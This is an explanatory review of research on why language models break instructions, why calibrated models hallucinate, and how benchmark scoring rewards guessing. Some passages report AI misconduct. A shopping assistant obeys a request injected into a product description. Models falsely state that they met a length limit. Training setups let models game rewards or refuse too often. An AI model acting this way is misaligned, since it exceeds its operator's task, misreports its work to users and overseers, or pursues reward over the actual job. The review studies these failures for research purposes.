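A model can fail to follow instructions in several ways. It may do a different task. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?" and gets the reply that the capital of France is Paris. The reply is true, but the model answered the question in English instead of translating it. The model may also break a rule about format or length, as in the three-paragraph answer about the pump's warranty. In a longer conversation, it may follow a rule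 at first and drop it later.

Finally, the model may follow the wrong person's instructions. The operator, the company that builds a product on a model, usually writes standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's messages. In an example from *HIPO* (2026), the system prompt limits the assistant to responding with questions, but the user asks for a direct answer. If the assistant gives one, it breaks the operator's rule.

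### When the prompt looks like a more common task

In training text, a question is usually followed by an answer and only rarely by a Spanish translation. Post-training has to overcome the habit this creates. Du, Wang and colleagues tested how well it does so in *Quantifying and Attributing the Hallucination of Large Language Models via Association Analysis* (2023). They gave models 150 problems with instructions to assume something false, such as that insulators conduct electricity, and to reason from it. They used a separate language model to measure how much less probable each false statement was than the true version.

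All five OpenAI models in the test, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, tended to make more errors when the false statements were less probable, though the link was statistically significant for only three. GPT-4 had a relatively high error rate. Du and colleagues suggest that it had more trouble following the instruction because it was better at predicting which text is likely.

The test was small and the models are old, but the same kind of error still occurs. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was asked to translate a French text into Korean. The text contained a question about the Hershey–Chase experiment, a classic DNA study, and the model answered the question in Korean instead of translating the text.

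### IFEval and unfamiliar rules

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues made rule-breaking easy to measure with a test called IFEval. Its 541 prompts use 25 types of rule that a short program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning "AI" at least three times. Within two years, the test left little room for models to improve. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues note in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) that many leading models scored over 80%, including some with only two billion weights.

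Models succeeded partly because developers had begun training them on examples generated from IFEval's list of rules. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types of rule, such as writing two statements for every question, and built a test called IFBench from them. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it.

*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested models on several versions of each IFEval prompt, made by rewording it, changing a rule slightly or adding a distraction. A model got credit only if it passed every version. GPT-5 lost 18.3% of its original score and the least robust model lost 61.8%, according to Kutomanov's review of such tests, *Instruction Capacity* (2026). Any model that sometimes fails will lose points under such strict scoring, but losses this large show that a high IFEval score is a poor guide to reliability.

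### Many rules at once

Real prompts often contain several rules. If a model meets each of n rules with probability p₁, p₂ and so on, and its failures are independent, the probability that it meets all of them is the product:

P(all) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

If a model follows each of ten rules 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it follows all ten in about 60% of its answers (0.95¹⁰). To follow all ten 95% of the time, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

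In practice, failures to follow different rules aren't fully independent. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave models up to ten rules at once and found, as expected, that the share of answers meeting every rule fell steadily as rules were added. But in its programming tasks, some models also became much worse at following some individual rules as the number of rules grew, so multiplying the success rates for single rules can overestimate how often a model will follow them all.

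Multiplying pass rates can also give too pessimistic an estimate. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, which on average passed 33.4% of tasks with one format rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Multiplying would have predicted about 11% with two and 4% with three. One likely reason for the gap is that the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model could solve within eight tries, which would have removed many of the hardest combinations.

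Following a rule and doing the task can also interfere with each other. Kutomanov cites experiments by Mittal (2026) in which adding a format rule cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Harder tasks made models break more format rules, especially rules about how the answer should end, but models followed prohibitions almost as well as on easier tasks.

Some tests use far more rules than most users would write. In IFScale (2025), models had to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report, and the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given 500. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules, varying the rules' format and position in the prompt. Kutomanov reports that with 80 rules, practically every answer from every model broke at least one, regardless of format or position.

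Kutomanov's own experiment was an attempt to measure how many rules a model can follow at once. GPT-4o mini had to replace words in a meaningless text, with one rule for each replaced word, and it made 95% of the replacements correctly with up to 37 or 38 rules. Most real rules are harder than swapping words, and the model dates from 2024, so the number is mainly useful for comparison if others repeat the test on newer models.

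### Current scores and longer reasoning

The table lists the best results on three tests that give credit only when a model meets every rule in a task. *SEIF* (2026) describes the design of AgentIF, and Kutomanov gives the results for AgentIF and AdvancedIF.

| Test | What the model receives | Best share of tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentIF (2025) | 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications, averaging 1,723 words and 11.9 rules | Under 30% |
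| AdvancedIF (2025) | 1,645 expert-written conversations with up to 20 criteria each, some with system prompts | 77.9% (GPT-5) |
| ComplexIF, format rules (2026) | 1,245 conversations of 4 to 10 user turns, with 1 to 3 rules | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ComplexIF, rules on matters such as tone or audience (2026) | 1,471 tasks with a median of 6 criteria | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

Models follow some rules much less reliably than others. In *ComplexIF*, they met 90.6% of individual criteria for things such as tone, persona or audience, but only 37.5% of format rules, which included placing a keyword at an exact position in the text. Most users rarely need such precision, so the format scores probably understate how well models do in everyday use. The scores for tone and audience are less certain, because they depend on which language model judges them. When three judges scored the same answers,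 their scores differed by about 7 percentage points on average, though they ranked the models almost identically. Models released since then probably do better on all of these tests.

Longer reasoning helps models follow format rules, plausibly because they can plan around the rules and check a draft before answering. Qwen3.5 27B passed 22.3% of ComplexIF's format tasks with reasoning off and 37.6% with it on. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, passed 12.7% at its lowest reasoning setting and 23.1% at its highest. With reasoning on, the Qwen model wrote thousands of tokens per answer instead of about 700, and no setting in this comparison reached 40%.

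### Rules that fade over a conversation

Multi-IF, a 2024 test, extends IFEval to three turns. The second and third turns each add a rule, and the earlier rules still apply. OpenAI's o1-preview met 87.7% of the requirements in the first turn and 70.7% in the third. Part of the drop must come from having more rules to follow, but models also increasingly broke rules they had followed earlier.

Another test from the same year, MMMT-IF, gave models rules to follow during conversations about images that lasted up to 20 turns. Repeating all the rules at the end of the prompt raised the share of rules that models followed by 22.3 percentage points on average. This means the models could follow many of these rules but had missed them when they appeared only earlier in the conversation.

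Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, separated the effect of a long conversation from the effect of many rules. They took rules from real chats, such as avoiding all pronouns, and tested 11 models in simulated 50-turn conversations. With one rule given at the start, average accuracy fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules given at the start, and by 63% when the user added the three rules one at a time. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost much less but still ended below 60% accuracy in both three-rule settings.

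When the user replaced the rule with a new one, accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. So the length of the conversation can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. The distance between the rule and the reply probably matters too. The model's own earlier replies may also contribute, because once one breaks the rule, the conversation contains an example that the model may copy.

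ComplexIF found no such fading. In its conversations of 4 to 10 user turns, models followed rules from the first turn as often as rules from the last. Ten turns may be too few for the effect to show. The test also scored only the final reply, and a strong model had written the earlier ones, so a weaker model's own mistakes couldn't build up.

The simplest remedy for a user is to repeat the instruction at the end of the prompt, which often restored compliance to 90–100% in Mittal's experiments.

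### Conflicts between operator and user

Chen and colleagues point out that instructions do not conflict in most real uses. Ordinary training examples therefore give a model little practice in deciding whose instruction ranks higher, so developers have to create examples that contain conflicts.

OpenAI's order of priority is set out by Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. OpenAI's own system message comes first, then the developer message, which the operator writes, then the user's messages, and finally text returned by tools such as web search. Guo and colleagues define the acceptable replies step by step:

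Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

B₀ contains every possible reply, and Cᵢ contains the replies that satisfy the i-th source of instructions, with sources ranked by priority. Suppose the operator requires English and the user asks for a single sentence. The model should write one English sentence, which satisfies both. If the user asks for French instead, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should follow the operator and reply in English.

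Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts. They kept the rules easy to follow, so that a failure would usually mean the model had chosen the wrong instruction. A program checked each reply. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards by refusing too often.

On separate tests of conflicting instructions, the model's score rose from 84% to 95% when the conflict was between system and user, and from 83% to 95% when it was between developer and user. It stayed at 86% for conflicts between system and developer. The model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%.

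Chen and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, found that the training sets OpenAI and NVIDIA had built included conflicts over how to do a task but no conflicts between two different tasks, the kind behind the translation errors. They created 9,544 examples in which the system message and the user message each ask the model to transform the other. For instance, the system message may ask the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The correct reply puts the tags around the user's request without carrying it out.

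They measured each model's performance with a conflict as a percentage of its performance without one. After training with direct preference optimisation, this figure rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 points for a Gemma 4 model. Qwen now translated the question about the Hershey–Chase experiment instead of answering it. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed little, rising by 1.7 points for Qwen and falling by 1.1 for Gemma. The training examples look nothing like normal requests, so the models seem to have learned to treat lower-priority text in general as material to work on.

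### Rewards for good content and for following rules

In preference training, people may favour a good answer that breaks a small rule over a dull one that follows it. The results for Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion weights, fit this explanation. Preference training raised its score from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval, which compares the general quality of answers, but only from 20.7 to 25.5 on IFBench. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so this evidence is only suggestive.

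Pyatkin and colleagues then trained this model by reinforcement learning, using a program that rewarded the model for each rule it met. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6 and its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2, but its AlpacaEval score dropped from 33.5 to 21.3. They illustrate the trade-off with a request for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models write a normal recipe and break the rule, while models trained this way tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest combining the program's reward with one for general quality.

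In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the job the reward was meant to encourage. Their training tasks ask for a whole document, attach rules to particular sections and include the main task as well as the rules. They report that training on these tasks is much less prone to reward hacking than training on the rules that Pyatkin and colleagues released. Rewards can also cover rules that a program can't check. Llama 4 Maverick's score on AdvancedIF rose by 6.7 points when it was trained with a reward given only if a judge model found that it had met every criterion.

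Without any further training, operators can also use a checking program to reject a reply that breaks a rule the program can check, and then ask the model for another. In *VerIF* (2025), two models had over 20% more success on IFEval with 64 tries at each prompt than with one, because they could often follow the rules but didn't do so every time.

### How these errors appear in use

A small format error can break an operator's software if it reads a model's output directly. Many programs expect JSON, a strict data format, and may be unable to read a reply that has a friendly sentence before the data. Test scores can hide this problem because IFEval and IFBench each have a "loose" score that removes the first or last line of a reply before checking it, which a real program might not do. Chen and colleagues describe a game in which the correct reply was exactly "[spin]", but a model wrote the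 action in Hebrew because a lower-priority instruction had asked for Hebrew.

Assistants can also go beyond the job their operator set them. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a shopping assistant was told to inspect search results for earbuds. One product description contained a request to search for graphics processors, and the assistant also ran that search. Tutoring assistants may give away an answer when the operator allows only hints. GPT-5-Mini avoided this in 96% of one set of OpenAI's tests before the training on conflicts and in 99% afterward.

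In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, models told to answer only from a document nearly always did so. But they are probably more likely to break this rule when the document doesn't contain an answer.

An assistant may also falsely claim to have met a requirement. It might end a 130-word summary by stating that the summary is under 100 words, possibly without having counted. Models can be poor at checking rules even when checking is their only task. Kutomanov reports that a judge model in *When Instructions Multiply* rated 65.7% of answers to ten-rule prompts as meeting every rule, while a program found that only 21.3% did. A user who needs a summary under 100 words can check its length with a word counter.

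### Comparing the three kinds of error

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) distinguishes factual, contextual and instruction-following errors, under slightly different names, but doesn't measure them separately. Four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights answered 50 questions from each of three sets, and a program compared their answers with an answer key. The error rates were 93% on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions (questions from Google searches) and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

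All three sets test whether an answer is right, so the rates can't show which of the three kinds of error is most common. The low rate on ARC-Challenge may be largely due to the multiple-choice format. Cherif also compared six ways of detecting wrong answers, and asking the model to rate its own answer worked best. Given one right and one wrong answer, the ratings would identify the wrong one 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

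*HAD*, the detection study by Xu and colleagues, compares how well a detector recognises each kind of error, not how often each occurs. Its detector, a model with 14 billion weights, caught 87.5% of replies that did the wrong task but only 44.1% of those that broke a requirement. It caught 63.3% of contradictions of the supplied text and 31.8% of wrongly recalled facts. A wrong task is usually obvious from the reply, but finding a broken requirement may take careful counting, and recognising a wrong fact takes knowledge that a small detector may lack. GPT-4o had inserted most of these errors into correct answers, so errors that models make on their own may be harder to catch.

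## Proofs that fitting language produces false statements, 2024–2026

In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues proved that for any model whose probabilities fit its training text, writing correct answers is at least as hard as telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The result extends a 2024 theorem about facts that nobody can work out from other facts. Both results hold even if every sentence in the training text is true, and neither depends on the design of the network.

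### Facts that follow no rule

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved the earlier theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. The theorem covers only arbitrary facts. One of their examples is a post reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Knowing what other people ate doesn't help a reader decide whether this is true. They see no statistical reason for errors on facts that follow a rule, such as 17 being less than 252,395. Anyone who understands numbers can see that this is true, even if nobody has written it down before.

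They imagined an ideal training set, a random sample of documents that are all true and contain at most one such fact each. The model then generates text without a prompt. A calibrated model has to give the facts missing from its sample about as much total probability as they have in the source of the sample. But it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, so it has to spread this probability over all unseen statements, nearly all of which are false.

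Alan Turing found a way to estimate the total probability of the facts missing from a sample, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. Suppose a sample has ten posts about lunches. Five report the same lunch, three report another, and the remaining two each report a lunch that no other post mentions. Turing's estimate is that the next post has a 2 in 10 chance of reporting a new lunch. The estimate is very rough with ten posts but becomes accurate with large samples.

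Kalai and Vempala proved that, apart from small correction terms, a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear only once in its training data, minus the model's miscalibration. If half of all posts about lunches appear only once, a calibrated model would invent about half of the lunches it writes about. They also described a calibrated algorithm whose hallucination rate is no higher than this share, so proving a much stronger bound would require further assumptions.

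The proof makes two strong assumptions: false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. A looser version lets that likelihood vary somewhat. The second assumption fails if, for example, Wilkins eats at Salumeria every Tuesday, and Kalai and Vempala accept that a model could learn such patterns and hallucinate less.

### Using a language model to sort answers

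*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) gives a theorem that includes prompts and abstentions, both of which the 2024 theorem left out. The newer theorem also applies to errors of any kind. The paper first presents it without prompts.

They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text follows a distribution p that contains no errors, and the model has its own distribution p̂. The is-it-valid problem is a sorting test in which half the items come from p and the other half are errors picked at random from E. A language model can take this test because it gives every text a probability. If the probability of a text is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, it counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem is:

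err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err_iiv is the share of test items it sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. If T is the set of texts above the threshold, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to T and the share of training text in T, |p̂(T) − p(T)|.

The proof deals with texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the sorting mistakes are errors that the model accepts. Each makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice that share. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the model rejects. Twice their share of the test equals p's total probability below the threshold, because p gives errors zero probability. The model's total probability there must be within δ of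 p's. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's total, since there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

Suppose someone asks for a birthday that the training text never mentioned, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is 1/365, just below the threshold, so the model classifies every date as an error. Only the true date is misclassified, but it makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and the actual rate is 364/365, which is almost the same.

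A model that always answers "1 January" would be wrong about as often, but its δ would be close to 1, so the bound would fall to about zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" would also have a δ close to 1 if abstentions are rare in the training text, and it would make no errors. The theorem therefore gives little information about badly calibrated models, which may make many errors or none.

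### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The theorem matters because pretraining pushes δ towards zero. To see why, take a trained model, multiply the probabilities of all texts in T by a number s, and rescale so that everything still adds up to one. At s = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the cross-entropy loss L is:

dL/ds = p̂(T) − p(T)

The size of this slope is δ. If texts in T make up 70% of the training text but the model gives them a total probability of only 60%, the slope is −0.1, and raising their probabilities slightly would lower the loss. Training that keeps lowering the loss would therefore close the gap.

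This argument assumes that the network can make such an adjustment and that training comes close to a minimum. A δ of zero is a weak form of calibration because it concerns only one threshold. Developers can estimate δ by comparing the share of their training text that lies above the threshold with the share of the model's own output that does.

The argument applies only to pretrained models, because post-training optimizes for more than this loss and made GPT-4 less well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable "only for base models", meaning models without post-training.

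### The singleton rate and birthdays

Kalai and colleagues then apply the theorem to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, this time with prompts. Each question c has one right answer, picked at random from a set of possible answers, and the training text either gives that answer or abstains. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

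err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The term min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The 2 above it reflects the two valid responses to each question, the right date and "I don't know".

The full proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. If the training data never answer a question, the trained model doesn't depend on the right answer, so the proof can treat that answer as if it were picked after training. On average, the model must then misclassify half of the test items about that question. Doubling err_iiv therefore gives the probability of meeting an unanswered question, which the singleton rate estimates by Turing's method.

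Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%. With 100 million training examples, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146, so a pretrained model's error rate must be at least 18% minus δ. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.90, which puts the bound far below zero. The bound becomes positive at about 330,000 examples. It is lower with less data because of the safety margins in the proof, and there is no reason to think a model trained on less data would make fewer errors.

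Kalai and colleagues also give a calibrated algorithm that comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer in the training data. On other questions, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. With the same 20% and 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20.1%. Adding more abstentions to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because a calibrated model abstains as often as the writers did, and writers abstain when they don't know the answer. Gao made a similar point about imitation in 2021.

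The theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that training examples are answered questions of the same sort users will later ask. Kalai and colleagues call the second assumption unrealistic but expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. Nearly every country's capital appears many times in training text, so the singleton rate for capitals is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

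### A test on films and invented biographies

In a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". Miao and Kearns had already tested the earlier theorem in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), using training data in which they could control how often each fact appeared.

Miao and Kearns first trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the hallucination rate to rise more slowly than the share of these facts because miscalibration rose as well. The exact relationship varied with the model and the data, so they treat the formula as a guide and don't use it to predict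 rates.

They then fine-tuned four small Transformers from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, models trained on data with fewer singletons hallucinated less. They also tried to reduce hallucination by making the models less calibrated. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the final stage of training one T5 model, its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. The repetition made the model overconfident about some true facts, so it was less likely to sample from the uncertain ones.

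The GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to today's chatbots, benefited less. Repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucinations by 8% to 10%, and repetition at the end increased them. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may also bring up the repeated facts too often. Their results support the link between singletons and errors, but the models were small and learned the facts in fine-tuning, where new facts can also interfere with old ones. Kalai and Vempala reviewed the paper for the journal, so their approval isn't entirely independent.

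### Models that can't represent the rule

In 2025 tests by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Missing facts can't explain these errors, because counting letters follows a rule. The researchers attribute such errors to a poor model. Let G be the set of all sorters that a type of model can produce with different choices of weights and threshold, and let opt(G) be the lowest error rate that any of them achieves on the is-it-valid problem. Since no sorter in G can have a lower error rate than opt(G), opt(G) can replace err_iiv in the theorem.

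A clear example is a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from only the two before it. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and use "his mind" when the sentence begins with "He". But at the gap, the model's only input is "out of", so it can't tell the two sentences apart. If they are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much training data it has.

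Tokens similarly make it harder for models to count letters, but DeepSeek-R1's success suggests that better models can overcome this. Kalai and colleagues also list questions that no computer can solve in practice, such as decrypting a message without the key. On these questions, a model has to abstain or risk an error.

### Invented references and limited memory

By this theory, language models should rarely invent references to books and articles. Authors, libraries and other papers mention the same publication many times, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations of early chatbots. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues say this doesn't contradict their theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate, and suggest that a neural network represents publications less reliably than a database would. BLOOM similarly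 got many trivia questions wrong despite being trained on thousands of relevant documents.

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, propose another cause, which is that a model has too little memory to separate facts from the many plausible falsehoods around them. They compare the model to a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores a set of items compactly. The filter recognises every item in the set but also wrongly accepts a share ε of other items. The memory it needs per stored item is at least:

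log₂(1/ε) bits

A filter that accepts only 1% of falsehoods needs about 6.6 bits per fact, and each halving of that share takes another bit. If there are 10,000 plausible falsehoods for every fact, this filter would still accept 100 of them per fact. To accept only one, it would need 13.3 bits per fact.

Guo and Li prove that when a model with limited memory judges statements and is scored by cross-entropy loss, it gets the lowest loss by giving high confidence to every fact and equally high confidence to some falsehoods. Forgetting some facts or being slightly unsure about everything would give a higher loss. Their proof assumes perfect data and a finite set of facts, and allows the model to reject any statement outside that set. So even a model that has seen every fact and can abstain may state some falsehoods with high confidence. If a developer makes it answer only above a confidence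 threshold, it will either still accept some falsehoods or refuse some facts.

In Guo and Li's experiments, small Transformers trained on random strings behaved this way, and so did larger pretrained models fine-tuned on invented identifiers and real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. It is less clear whether memory is this limited for ordinary facts, since large models have hundreds of billions of weights. Guo and Li argue that only a small part of this capacity is available for any one type of arbitrary fact, because grammar and reasoning do more to lower the training loss. Their theory explains why retrieval helps even with facts that appear often in training text, since a model with the document in its prompt doesn't need to have stored the fact.

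### Why supplied facts and instructions need other causes

Singletons and limited memory can explain factual errors, but the pump's 18-month warranty is in the prompt, so it doesn't matter how rarely the training text mentioned it. Kalai and Vempala write that there is "no clear statistical argument" for contextual errors like this, because a system could check its answer against the source and discard it if they disagree.

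The is-it-valid theorem still applies, since E can contain any kind of error. But a good sorter would accept "18 months" and reject "24 months" every time, so err_iiv would be zero and the theorem would give no minimum error rate. The theory can therefore explain contextual errors only if something makes the model a poor sorter. Kalai and colleagues treat the miscounted Ds as an answer that contradicts the prompt, and attribute the error to the model. They also mention prompts unlike the training text, such as one asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. The question about walking to the car wash is probably a similar case.

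None of these papers analyses instruction-following errors separately, so we can only infer how the theory applies to these errors. Placing a keyword at an exact position in a text resembles counting letters, and a model may fail at it for similar reasons. When a model answers a French question instead of translating it as instructed, the most likely cause is that the prompt resembles a more common task.

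The theorem's assumption that training text contains no errors is also much less realistic for instruction-following. A model that perfectly fitted web pages full of unanswered questions would leave many questions unanswered, even if it were excellent at sorting valid responses from errors. The reference texts used to train early summarisers had a similar flaw. In both cases the model can go wrong by imitating its training text accurately, and the obvious remedy is better training examples.

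### Claims that hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a much broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and the output of a correct function, where a computer can calculate both. No model can learn every function a computer can calculate, so any model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong.

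Proofs of this type usually rely on a diagonal argument. If all possible models and all questions are numbered, one can define a task whose right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, whose right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model then gets at least one question wrong. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how often a model will fail on questions that people ask. It also defines a hallucination as any output that differs from the right answer, so "I don't know" counts as one whenever the question has an answer.

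In *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Cossio (2025) concludes that models can't eliminate their own hallucinations and need outside help, such as retrieval or human review. That may be good advice, but a proof that some errors will remain doesn't show that a model's own checks are useless. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the inevitability proofs' conclusion that some errors must remain, but argue that it can't explain the problems people have with language models in practice.

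Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable. Their counterexample is a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers whatever these cover and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be a very limited chatbot, so the harder question is how much a system can do without making errors.

### How much a model can say without errors

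Kleinberg and Mullainathan studied this question in 2024 with a game. An opponent picks a language, which is an infinite set of valid strings, from a list of languages that the algorithm knows. The opponent then reveals the strings one by one. After each, the algorithm must produce a valid string that the opponent hasn't shown. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always reach a point after which it makes no more errors, even though nobody tells it whether its strings are valid.

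The algorithm may avoid errors by producing only a tiny part of the language. Kalavasis and colleagues showed in 2025 that, for many collections of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or miss some valid ones. A chatbot could likewise avoid errors by saying only a few safe things. Kleinberg and Wei later showed that the trade-off is milder than it first seemed. Their algorithm covers at least half of the language, as measured in the long run, and still makes only a finite number of errors. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because it can't repeat the strings that the opponent reveals, and those may make up the other half.

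Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, let the algorithm keep making errors forever, but at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they construct a collection of languages that an algorithm can handle at that rate but at no lower one. They also construct collections in which coverage cannot exceed a certain limit, however much the algorithm hallucinates.

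These collections are uncountable, so no numbered list could contain all their languages. Computer programs can define only countably many languages, and the earlier results already guarantee finitely many errors for those. The new results therefore have little direct bearing on chatbots. The game also has no prompts and no way to abstain, and it does not account for how long the algorithm takes to stop making errors.

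### Giving up calibration isn't enough

Since Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as miscalibration grows, a developer might hope to avoid hallucinations by making a model less calibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this doesn't work by itself. They keep the assumptions that true statements are rare and that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true, but drop calibration. If a model gives any probability to statements outside its training data, it has some chance of producing a false one, with a probability of at least:

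1 − K/|U|

K is the largest possible number of true statements, and |U| is the number of plausible statements missing from the training data. With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, a new statement has at most a one in a million chance of being true. Spreading probability over many new statements or concentrating it on one doesn't help, because any new statement is almost certainly false. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements of this kind.

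The calculator isn't a counterexample to this result, which assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true. New sums don't fit that assumption because they follow a rule. Das and Srivastava count a statement as true only if the source of the training data could have contained it, so a correct fact that the source would never include counts as a hallucination.

Das and Srivastava tested the idea with simple word-prediction models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. They and four language models judged whether each newly generated text could pass as a review. The share of new texts closely tracked the share judged to be failures. But such simple models write a lot of nonsense, and the researchers leave open whether the link holds for modern language models.

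In their framework, a model can avoid hallucination only by never going beyond its training data. Outside that framework, they suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce errors while the model still produces new statements. Post-training can supply such feedback and teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most of the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing instead.

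## Tests and rewards that favour guessing, 2025–2026

Developers have several ways to make a model abstain more often, including training it on example answers that say "I don't know". Models still give false answers despite these methods, and Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this to how tests are scored. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong guess. Developers use these scores to choose training data, training methods and which models to release. A change that makes a model abstain instead of guessing can therefore look like a loss of ability.

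### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test asks when the pump manufacturer started business, and the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right. Under right-or-wrong scoring, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is also better with a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly, or with any other chance above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove the general case by noting that some answer must earn the point, so at least one possible answer has a chance above zero, and giving that answer earns more on average than abstaining.

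A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and let q be the probability that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is:

q − L · (1 − q)

This is above zero only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). A test designer who wants models to answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold t should therefore set the penalty at:

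L = t/(1 − t)

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives 2 as the penalty for 75%, but a penalty of 2 puts the threshold at 67%.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2 points on average, and one that is 80% likely gains 0.2.

A test can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving three quarters of a point for abstaining. Scoring rules that discourage guessing are not new; India's JEE entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT used them.

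### What popular tests reward

In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four well-known leaderboards. Nine scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. These included the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, the instruction-following test IFEval, and Humanity's Last Exam.

The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with faults such as hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer.

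Humanity's Last Exam also scores calibration, but a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time.

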